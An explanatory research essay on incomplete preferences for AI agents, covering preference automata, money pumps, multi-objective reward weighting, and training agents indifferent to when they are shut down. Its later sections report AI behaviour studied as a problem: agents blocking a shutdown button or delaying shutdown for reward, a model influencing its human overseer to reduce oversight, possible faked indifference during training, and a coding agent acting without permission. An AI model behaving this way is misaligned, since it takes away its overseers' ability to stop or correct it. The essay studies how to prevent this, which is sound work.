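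The theorem assumes completeness, so it doesn't cover Bob. If his robot can guarantee p2 or p3 but has no chance of p1, neither guarantee is at least as good as the other, and no policy is optimal in this sense. But an undominated policy exists whenever the set of possible trajectories is finite. Maximising the expected value of any one-way score, such as 3, 1, 1 and 0, produces one. No policy can dominate the result under the strong order, because a dominating policy would have a higher expected score.

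### Planning with a preference automaton

Rahmani and colleagues built a planner that finds undominated policies for uncertain environments. It combines a model of the environment with the preference automaton, so each combined state records the robot's situation and the automaton's memory of the run so far. For each set in the chosen stochastic order, the planner then has the objective of maximising the probability that the run ends in that set. In the garden, the weak order produces three objectives: p1, "p1 or p2", and "p1 or p3". Rahmani and colleagues prove that any Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated under the chosen order.

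In the test, the robot's battery lasted 12 steps. The weather was dry at the start, with a 20% chance of rain at the next step, and this chance rose by 20 percentage points with each further dry step. The environment had 10,460 states, and the combined model had 36,649. Building both took about five seconds.

Computing every Pareto-optimal policy is generally infeasible. Rahmani and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each stochastic order and found the policy that maximised each weighted sum. Within each order, none of these policies dominated another, as expected from the theorem. The table shows four of their policies for the weak order, with probabilities rounded.

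| Weights on p1, "p1 or p2", "p1 or p3" | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 7% | 81% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 20% | 36% | 43% | 1% |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 24% | 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 24% | 19% | 55% | 2% |

All four policies are undominated, but their chances of achieving p2 range from 1% to 81%. The chance of achieving p1 stays below 25% whatever its weight, because the robot needs all 12 steps to achieve it and any delay from the rain or the bird makes it impossible.

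Adding up the weights gives each goal a single score. Goal p1 is in all three sets, so it gets all three weights, while p2 and p3 get one weight each and p4 gets none. With the weights in the first row, the scores are 1, 0.541, 0.318 and 0. So when this planner chooses, it maximises one number that ranks p2 above p3. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, Bob's preorder remains available, and a person can inspect or change the weights.

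The weights alone don't determine which goal the robot is likely to reach. In the last row, p2 has a higher score than p3, but the robot reaches p3 nearly three times as often. The tulips are seven steps from its starting point, and visiting them first keeps p1 possible. If time then runs out, the run ends as p3.

When movement was unreliable, the policy reached p2 more often than p3, although Bob's preferences stayed the same throughout. With equal weights under the weak order and reliable movement, it reached p3 70% of the time and p2 5% of the time. When the robot moved in the intended direction only 70% of the time, the chance of p3 fell to 12% and the chance of p2 rose to 82%. Under the strong and weak* orders, the chance of p2 rose to 93% and 95%, respectively. These results show that the planner can handle an incomplete preorder at this scale, but they come from one simulated garden,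 and no person judged the policies.

A different planner avoids weights by comparing only the outcomes that a policy can guarantee. Kulkarni and colleagues consider games against an opponent with opposite preferences, where each player wants the best worst case. They assign rank 0 to outcomes that nothing beats, set those aside, assign rank 1 to outcomes that nothing remaining beats, and so on. They show that these ranks are enough to find strategies with an undominated guarantee, even though they don't capture the whole preorder. In the garden, p1 has rank 0, p2 and p3 have rank 1, and p4 has rank 2. The ranks would not help Bob's robot choose between the bold and cautious plans, because both can end in p4.

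### Choosing among the policies that remain

Suppose that the battery is too low for p1, but the robot can guarantee either p2 or p3. It has several ways to choose.

The robot could ask Bob which outcome he prefers, which helps if nobody has asked him before or if he might know more now than he did then. If he has already said that he can't rank the two, the robot can still ask him to decide, since people often have to choose between things they can't rank. It should then record his answer as a decision about this run. Storing it as a preference would repeat the error that forced choices introduce into training data.

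Deferring, as in the assistance game of Benavoli and colleagues, gives Bob control of what happens next instead of only asking him a question. This protects him from a robot that is wrong about his preferences, but he has to be available. A robot with only a few steps of battery left may not be able to wait, and one that stops at every incomparable pair may do very little work.

Randomising doesn't need anyone's attention or systematically favor either goal, but a mixture of two undominated policies can itself be dominated. Suppose one policy guarantees p2, another guarantees p3, and a third leads to p1 half the time and to p2 and p3 a quarter of the time each. Under the strong order, the third policy doesn't dominate the first, because its chance of "p1 or p2" is only 75%, and it doesn't dominate the second for the same reason. But it does dominate a coin flip between them, which never leads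 to p1 and gives "p1 or p2" and "p1 or p3" only a 50% chance each. A robot that randomises should therefore check the mixture for dominance, as well as the policies in it.

Another rule is to keep the current plan unless a strictly better one becomes available. This makes the robot predictable, but the result depends on the plan it started with. The robot can also miss gains that come from combining changes. Suppose Bob's preferences have two scores, and one change would add 3 to the first score and subtract 1 from the second, while another would do the reverse. The robot would refuse each change on its own, though the two together would add 2 to both scores.

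Weights would let it accept both changes, and they make the choice explicit and easy to repeat. But no setting is neutral, not even equal weights, because multiplying one score by ten leaves the preorder unchanged and gives that score ten times as much influence. Whoever sets the weights has to decide how much of one thing is worth how much of another, which is the comparison Bob couldn't make.

### The money pump

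The standard argument against incomplete preferences is that they allow a series of acceptable choices to end badly. Bob prefers A+ (ten tulips) to A (nine tulips) but can't rank either against B (a run that meets p2). The robot is about to carry out A+ when someone offers B in exchange. Bob doesn't prefer A+ to B, so the robot may accept. The person then offers A in exchange for B, and the robot may accept again. It now has A, although it could have kept A+, which Bob prefers. If Bob also can't rank B against runs with eight or seven tulips, the person can repeat the trades, removing another tulip each time.

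Nothing in Bob's preferences requires the robot to accept these offers. The objection is that nothing in them tells it to refuse, either.

One reply is to add a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it gave up earlier. After exchanging A+ for B, the robot would refuse A, because A is worse than the A+ it gave up. It would keep B, which is not worse than anything it has had.

If the agent can always keep what it has, this rule never makes it refuse an offer that is better than its current option. Suppose such an offer were worse than something the agent gave up earlier. By transitivity, the option it gave up would also be better than the current one, so the rule would have prevented the agent from choosing the current option.

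The drawback is that the agent needs a memory, because its choices depend on its past. A robot that began with B may exchange it for A, while a robot that exchanged A+ for B may not, even though both face the same two options. In a 2022 book, Johan Gustafsson defends the money-pump argument using the principle that what is rational at a given point depends only on the options still available. On this view, A+ is irrelevant to the second exchange once the robot can no longer get it. Defenders of the rule can reply that an agent may reasonably carry out a plan, and that a plan's merits depend on what it replaced.

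The pump also fails against an agent that foresees both offers and compares complete plans. The agent can keep A+, exchange once and finish with B, or exchange twice and finish with A. Exchanging twice is worse than keeping A+, so the agent rejects that plan before the first offer. It still has to follow its chosen plan when the second offer comes. The agent needs the rule about past options mainly for offers it didn't expect.

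The missed gains described above raise a more difficult objection. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit in advance to combinations of trades that it would refuse one at a time. An agent that commits to every such combination begins to act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its scores. More generally, in a finite problem where the agent may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected scores. If the agent plans everything at the start and chooses a Pareto-optimal policy, its behaviour in that problem alone can't show that its preferences are incomplete. It can still use different weights in different problems, which an agent with one fixed complete ranking could not do.

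### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences to keep them from resisting shutdown. He did so in response to his own impossibility result, which Benavoli and colleagues summarise. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

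Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long trajectory with ten coins to a long one with nine, but has no preference between either of them and one cut short by shutdown. These preferences follow the same pattern as A+, A and B, so no single score can represent them.

Suppose an agent collects five coins if someone shuts it down early and ten if nobody does, and early shutdown has a 50% chance. The agent could spend one coin to block the shutdown button, which would reduce that chance to 1%. An agent that maximises expected coins would block it, because its expected total would rise from 7.5 to 8.95. Thornley's agent would compare the two options separately for each trajectory length. Blocking would leave it with four coins instead of five on a short trajectory and nine instead of ten on a long one, so it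 would not block the button. In a 2025 paper, Thornley proves that this kind of preference, together with other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

The training scheme still uses a numerical reward. In 2024, Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids, where the agents could affect how long an episode lasted. They grouped the episodes into series. The reward in each episode was, in essence,

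λⁿ · c / m,

where c is the number of coins the agent collected, m is the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length, n is the number of earlier episodes in the series in which it chose the same length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of lengths that offer more coins. The factor λⁿ makes it costly to keep choosing the same length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, a series has two episodes, and the agent always collects every available coin. If it always chooses the long trajectory, it earns a total reward of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it chooses each length with equal probability, it repeats the same length half the time and earns 1.95 on average. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't tell which episode of the series it is in, so random choice is the best it can do. The agents in the experiment learned to collect coins effectively at each length and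 to choose between lengths at random.

The experiment showed that the reward produces the intended behavior in simple agents, but it is weaker evidence about what more capable agents would prefer. An agent with no preference could choose at random, but so could an agent that wanted to avoid shutdown and recognised that it was in training, until training ended. The agent's preferences also concern only the length of its own trajectory, so they give it no reason to keep its shutdown button working or to make sure that any agents it builds can be shut down. An agent that won't give up anything to avoid shutdown may also take too little care to avoid being destroyed by accident, since an accident also ends its trajectory early.

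Another concern is that an agent may face pressure to complete its preferences, though it isn't clear that this applies here. In the coin example, blocking the button makes the agent worse off at every length, so committing to block it would bring no gain to offset the loss.

Benavoli and colleagues prefer to give the shutdown instruction absolute priority. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. This ranking is complete, so the money pump doesn't arise. It resembles the tie-breaking preferences of Colaço Carr and colleagues, which no reward can express but which still have an optimal policy. However, absolute priority can make the agent too cautious when outcomes are uncertain. If one action had a one-in-a-billion chance of interfering with a shutdown instruction and another had none, the agent would have to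 take the safer action even if that meant abandoning its task.

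## What would the extension require for language models?

For language models, the extension would require changes to the labels people give, the model that learns from them, the objective that trains the policy, and how the finished system chooses. Researchers have tried parts of this, but no one seems to have published an experiment in which a model learned a preorder over a language model's trajectories from people's comparisons.

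### Two runs on one coding task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug by the end of the day. In one run, the agent asks permission before each change and finishes the next morning. In another, it changes the files without asking, finishes by noon and then reports what it did. She would most like the agent to ask first and finish on time, and least like it to do neither. She can't rank the two runs, which fall between these extremes. Her preferences have the same structure as Bob's, and they also depend on the order of events, because a request for permission is of little use after the change.

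| Stage | Usual practice | What the coding case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label | She picks the better run or, on some forms, declares a tie | A separate answer for runs she can't rank |
| Learned model | One score for each run | Several scores, or a place in a partial order, based on the sequence of events |
| Training objective | Raise the expected score | Make worse runs rarer without favoring either of the two middle runs |
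| Deployment | Produce whatever training made likely | Notice that two plans are incomparable, then apply a rule for choosing |

The four answers that Drago and colleagues allow would provide the label, but collecting it would be slow. If reading and comparing two transcripts took ten minutes, the 10,000 random comparisons that usually sufficed for the garden's automaton would take about 1,700 hours, while the 22 well-chosen ones would take less than four.

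People label finished runs, but a deployed agent has to choose between plans before it carries one out. Before making its first change, it therefore has to notice if the user can't rank those plans. It could then ask once whether the user wants to approve each change or read a report at the end.

### Several scores that end as one

Most work on language models with several objectives starts from attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the typical approach, in which engineers train a separate reward model for each attribute and add up the scores with fixed weights before fine-tuning the language model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even reward models with many dimensions generally rely on a linear combination for the final decision. Similarly, when engineers train models for reasoning and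 want shorter answers, they typically combine a reward for accuracy with a penalty for length, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Suppose that two reward models score the coding runs for care and speed. The ask-first run gets (0.9, 0.3) and the report-later run gets (0.4, 0.9). With weight w on care and 1 − w on speed, the totals are

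0.3 + 0.6w for the ask-first run and 0.9 − 0.5w for the report-later run.

The ask-first run has the higher total if w is above about 0.55. The separate scores conflict, but the total does not show this. An engineer who sets w to 0.5 instead of 0.6 has decided, perhaps without realising it, that the agent should not ask permission.

We can't recover the developer's preorder just by leaving out the sum. One run might ask before every change but take a week, scoring (0.9, 0), while another takes an hour but skips asking about one spelling mistake, scoring (0.85, 0.9). She would easily prefer the one-hour run, but the multi-utility rule leaves the two unranked because each scores higher on one attribute. Bob's two scores didn't have this problem because each was a complete ranking of his outcomes, with the trade-offs already made.

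Drago and colleagues describe another approach, which assumes the expert combines the objectives in her head using weights the program isn't given. That would handle the one-hour run, but it also implies she can rank every pair.

Fixed weights can also rule out compromises. Suppose a third run asks permission only for changes that are hard to undo, and scores (0.6, 0.55). Neither of the original runs is better on both attributes, so the third run is undominated. Its total is 0.55 + 0.05w, which beats the ask-first run only if w is below 0.45 and the report-later run only if w is above 0.64. No weight meets both conditions, so no fixed weighting would select the compromise. A fair coin flip between the two original runs would have better average scores, (0.65, 0.6), but the developer would still get one of those two runs rather than a compromise.

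*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses this weakness by changing the weights during training. It reports better trade-offs than fixed weights, in fewer training steps. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) instead uses an algorithm that converges to a point where no objective can improve without a loss on another. It was tested on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. In the coding case, a policy that always asks and one that never asks could both be such points, so the convergence guarantee doesn't determine which one the developer gets.

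### Weights in the prompt

Other methods let the user set the trade-off. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single language model to follow weights written at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the program draws a set of weights, adds them to the prompt, and rewards the response by the corresponding weighted sum.

One alternative trains a separate policy for every weighting of the objectives. Another, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. This assumes that averaging the parameters also blends the models' behavior.

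A single model's results depend on which objective weights are used to train it. Lee and colleagues found that weights drawn mostly from near the middle worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but produced only a narrow range of trade-offs for humor and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps changing the distribution to favor the weights on which the current policy performs worst. They tested it on two datasets of helpful and harmless answers and on a summarisation task, with up to three objectives. It gave the best set of trade-offs on most tasks and took 8.95 GPU hours to train, about a tenth of what it takes to train one policy per set of weights.

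This works for a user who can state her weights, but the developer can't, just as Bob couldn't. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that approximates the range of undominated trade-offs without asking users for weights, but something still has to select a trade-off from that range.

But she might be able to give a range of weights. Suppose she is sure that care deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.7. We can then say that she prefers one run to another if the first has a higher total at every weight in the range. The totals change linearly with w, so we only need to check the two ends.

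| Run | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks first, finishes the next morning | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Reports later, finishes by noon | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Asks every time, takes a week | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Skips one trivial request, takes an hour | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The first two runs remain incomparable, and the one-hour run now ranks above the week-long run. The two columns are a multi-utility representation of her preferences. A model like the one Lee and colleagues trained could use such a range without retraining, by producing a response for each end of the range and checking whether the responses differ in a way that matters. But somebody would still have to learn the range from her answers, and the attributes would have to cover everything she cares about.

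### Preference models that score pairs

General preference models give up on scoring each response separately and predict the result of each comparison directly. In the version that *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced, a network turns each response x into a list of numbers v(x), and the score for a pair is

s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ W v(y), where Wᵀ = −W.

The condition on W means that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. The probability that people choose x over y is σ(s(x, y)).

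This formula can represent preferences that form a cycle. If each response is a list of two numbers, we can draw it as an arrow of length 1, and for the simplest W, s is the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three arrows 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or 70%. A single score per response can get at most two of these three comparisons right. On four datasets built to contain cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports 100% accuracy for its model and between 50% and 63% for the Bradley–Terry model.

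Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list length, the original formula can't represent some cycles together with a response that beats every response in them. They solve this by adding an ordinary score difference, r(x) − r(y), to the formula.

The advantage shrinks on less artificial data. Huang and colleagues trained the models on a standard preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model identifies good answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Bradley–Terry scored 70.1%, the general model at most 70.1% and the combined model at most 71.0%. They emphasize the Ties part of the benchmark, where questions have several equally valid answers, so it also tests indifference. The combined model scored 74.5% there and Bradley–Terry 73.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the difference a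 single question.

These models don't require transitivity, as preorders do, but they still assume completeness by assigning every pair a probability, although the developer's preferences are incomplete. The closest they can come to "incomparable" is 50%, which is also the probability they assign when a response is compared with itself, since s(x, x) = −s(x, x) implies s(x, x) = 0. A prediction of 50% for the two coding runs could mean that developers consider them equally good, that they can't rank them and choose at random, or that half firmly prefer one run and half the other. The training data record only which response was chosen, so all three situations produce the same labels.

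Predictions for several pairs contain more information. Suppose we add a slightly faster ask-first run. Developers choose it over the original ask-first run 90% of the time, and they choose each ask-first run over the report-later run half the time. As in the tulip example, the Bradley–Terry model can't fit these percentages, but a general preference model can, because it doesn't have to derive them from one score per run. The percentages rule out the possibility that every developer considers the report-later run exactly as good as both ask-first runs. They don't prove incomparability, because they would be the same if half of the developers ranked the report-later run above both ask-first runs and half ranked it below both.

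### Training by self-play

Nash learning uses such a preference model to train a policy. Training is set up as a game in which two policies each write a response and the preference model gives the probability that each wins. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

On the three coding runs, this aim fits the developer's preorder well. The slower ask-first run, which the preorder ranks below the faster one, can't be part of an equilibrium, because the faster one beats it 90% of the time and does at least as well against the report-later run. Any mixture of the other two runs, which are incomparable in the preorder, is an equilibrium.

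We can also work out which mixture training would reach. In self-play preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues build on, each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its chance of beating the current policy. Suppose the three runs start with equal probability. The report-later run wins exactly half of its comparisons against any mixture, so its share stays at one third if the steps are small. The slower ask-first run loses its share to the faster one, which ends with two thirds. Training therefore favors the faster ask-first run over the report-later run by 2 to 1, whereas the standard objective would have favored it by about 300 to 1.

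The starting model thus determines how often each of the incomparable runs occurs. These frequencies are arbitrary too, but training doesn't exaggerate the differences between them. The finished policy still can't detect when it faces an incomparable pair, so it has no basis for deciding when to ask. The calculation also assumes that the preference model predicts exactly 50%. If noise in the data made it predict 51% for one of the runs, training would slowly make that run dominant.

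Huang and colleagues tested a form of self-play that emphasises the ordinary score early in training and the cyclic part later. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its win rate was 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for standard self-play with a Bradley–Terry model. Language models judged the responses, each to a single prompt, so the result is evidence about chat answers rather than long agent runs.

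### Turning a transcript into events

A preference automaton could handle the order of events in the coding task with at most 16 states, because it needs to track only four yes-or-no facts: whether the next change has approval, whether any earlier change lacked it, whether the deadline has passed, and whether the agent has reported its work.

An automaton can't take a raw transcript as input. Rahmani and colleagues define each input symbol as the set of basic statements that are true at a given step. With six statements, such as "the agent requests permission" and "the agent changes a file", there are 2⁶ = 64 possible symbols. Some component has to convert thousands of words of conversation, code and program output into a sequence of these symbols.

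Some events are easy to detect because software logs them, such as when the agent changed a file and whether the tests passed. Permission is harder to detect. If the developer writes "fine, go ahead with the parser", a detector has to determine whether her approval covers a change to a shared library that the parser uses. A mistake here can change the run's rank. If a detector classifies each event correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will classify every event in a 40-event run correctly 67% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the figure falls to 13%.

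There seems to be no published measurement of how well language models extract events for a preference automaton. The closest evidence comes from judging the quality of an agent's steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by tool-using agents, with 8,509 steps labeled by people, who agreed with each other 89.1% of the time. Runs average about 8.5 steps, so if disagreements were independent, two people would agree on every step in only about 37% of runs. Language models had particular trouble telling neutral steps from mistakes. Deciding whether a step was useful is probably harder than deciding whether the agent asked a question, so an event detector might do better. But a coding task can easily take far more than eight steps, which gives the detector more chances to make an error.

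A reward model that reads the whole run would not need a list of events. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks for tool use mainly check individual actions, and introduces Plan-RewardBench to test judgments about whole runs. Reward models and general language models compare pairs of runs, and the paper analyses how their failures relate to run length. A good result would show that a model can read a long run well enough to pick the better one, but not that it can recognise a pair that people can't rank.

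### The nearest experiment

The language-model experiment that comes closest to an incomplete preorder uses Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference about when they stop. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with the same kind of reward as the earlier small-grid experiments. Each prompt described a coin the model could reach in the time available and a more valuable one it could reach only by pressing a button to delay shutdown. The model chose from five plans.

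On 1,000 test prompts, a model trained with an ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The model trained with the new reward did so on 436 prompts, and on the other 564 it left the button alone and took the smaller coin. It never chose a plan that was worse than another plan of the same length.

Cullen and colleagues define a lack of preference as random choice, so an even split on one prompt wouldn't distinguish incomparability from indifference. But the model's choices stayed close to even on average across prompts with different coin values, which resembles the small-improvement pattern.

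A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and prompts from 40 families of tasks. On 500 prompts from families held out of training, training lowered the probability of choosing a long trajectory from 99.5% to 49% for Qwen and from 79% to 50% for Llama. The researchers then gave the models a type of choice they had not seen in training. A model could make early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower expected score at each possible length, which raised its expected score overall. The average probability of accepting this trade fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. An agent that fully met the proposal's conditions would never accept it.

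The trained Llama model was still reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score at every length, even though a neutral agent should have done it. This suggests that it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown, a preference about shutdown that the researchers did not intend.

These experiments show that training can give a language model behavior that no single score over trajectories would explain. However, the researchers decided in advance which trajectories should be incomparable and wrote that into the reward, so the model didn't have to learn it from anyone's answers. Trajectory length is also easy to measure, whereas the developer's preorder depends on whether the agent had permission, which is much harder to detect. We can learn which pairs she considers incomparable only from her answers.

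### The case for one score

The extension may be unnecessary. A coding agent has to produce some run, and if the developer can't rank two runs, she has no complaint about getting either. As long as the score agrees with all her strict preferences, any ranking it invents affects only choices where she has no strict preference.

Prompts can also settle many trade-offs. A reward model for language takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it can score the ask-first run higher when the developer has written "check with me before you change anything" and the report-later run higher when she has written "I need this by noon". Her preferences may be incomplete only until she explains what she needs. Some methods already handle reasoning length in a similar way, by putting an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" in the prompt and rewarding the model for following it.

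A third argument is that RLHF works well in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines why it does, given that reward modelling violates basic principles of social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. When several people label every pair, the fitted scores rank responses by the average share of comparisons they win, which is the Borda count. Suppose three people rank x above y above z, and two rank y above z above x. A 60% majority prefers x to each of the others, which makes x the Condorcet winner. But x wins 60% of its comparisons and y wins 70%, so the reward model ranks y first.

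Xiao and colleagues prove that this can't happen if exactly one person labels each pair of responses. Every comparison then has a single recorded winner, and a response that beats all the others gets the highest score. If the recorded choices form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it. The theorem holds even if different people label different pairs or the choices are circular, but it requires a label for every pair. This fits a procedure OpenAI described in 2022, in which labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt.

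Even under this condition, reward modelling doesn't meet two other principles that Xiao and colleagues consider. One of them, Pareto optimality, requires the scores to respect any comparison on which all the recorded labels agree. If three labels form a circle, the model gives all three responses the same score, although each label named a winner. Xiao and colleagues describe the good behavior as largely incidental, because it results from developers paying for only one label per pair to save money. For data from several labelers, they recommend training on the majority's choice for each pair. If each labeler has a complete, transitive ranking, this restores all the principles they consider.

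The theorem assumes that people always pick a winner, so it doesn't address incomparability. Xiao and colleagues mention that ties can be "resolved arbitrarily". Suppose a labeler correctly prefers the faster ask-first run to the slower one, then flips a coin to decide each comparison with the report-later run. There are four equally likely results. In three of them, the labels form a complete ranking, with the report-later run at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, and training will reproduce that ranking. In the fourth, the labels form a cycle and the scores are equal. Majority votes don't remove the problem, since they turn a split of 51 to 49 into the same training label as a unanimous choice.

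### Where an invented ranking does harm

The argument that the agent has to choose anyway is strongest for one user and one low-stakes task. But a company trains one model for many developers, and if the reward model scores one run slightly higher than another with no basis in people's preferences, optimisation can make the agent choose that run almost every time. If the higher score goes to the run in which the agent acts first and reports later, the agent will almost never ask permission unless the prompt tells it to, and developers who would have liked to decide this themselves might not learn that there was a choice.

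An invented ranking also affects cases that nobody labeled. With equal weights on care and speed, a gain of 0.6 in speed outweighs a loss of 0.5 in care. The developer may not mind this when the agent is editing a test file, but the same weights apply when the agent is about to alter a customer database, and Fan notes that failures in tool use often have irreversible effects. If the model kept the scores separate, the comparison would stay open, and the agent could treat that as a reason to ask the developer. A scalar reward model could also learn to require permission for databases, but only if the training data included enough such cases and labelers ranked care first.

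Prompts help less when the agent can influence the user's instructions. Benavoli and colleagues show that if a person's utility is the sum of a value for the task and a value for shutdown, a robot can be both useful and willing to shut down only if the person's preference about shutdown depends on what she has said. That is, she wants the robot to stop if she tells it to and to continue if she doesn't. They consider this simple to state but hard to learn from preference data.

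In a separate test by Cullen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but this reduced oversight. It did so on 91% of prompts after training with the ordinary reward, compared with 47% after training with the reward that makes different lengths incomparable. Prompting the model trained with the ordinary reward to stop when told would not remove its incentive to prevent people from telling it to stop.
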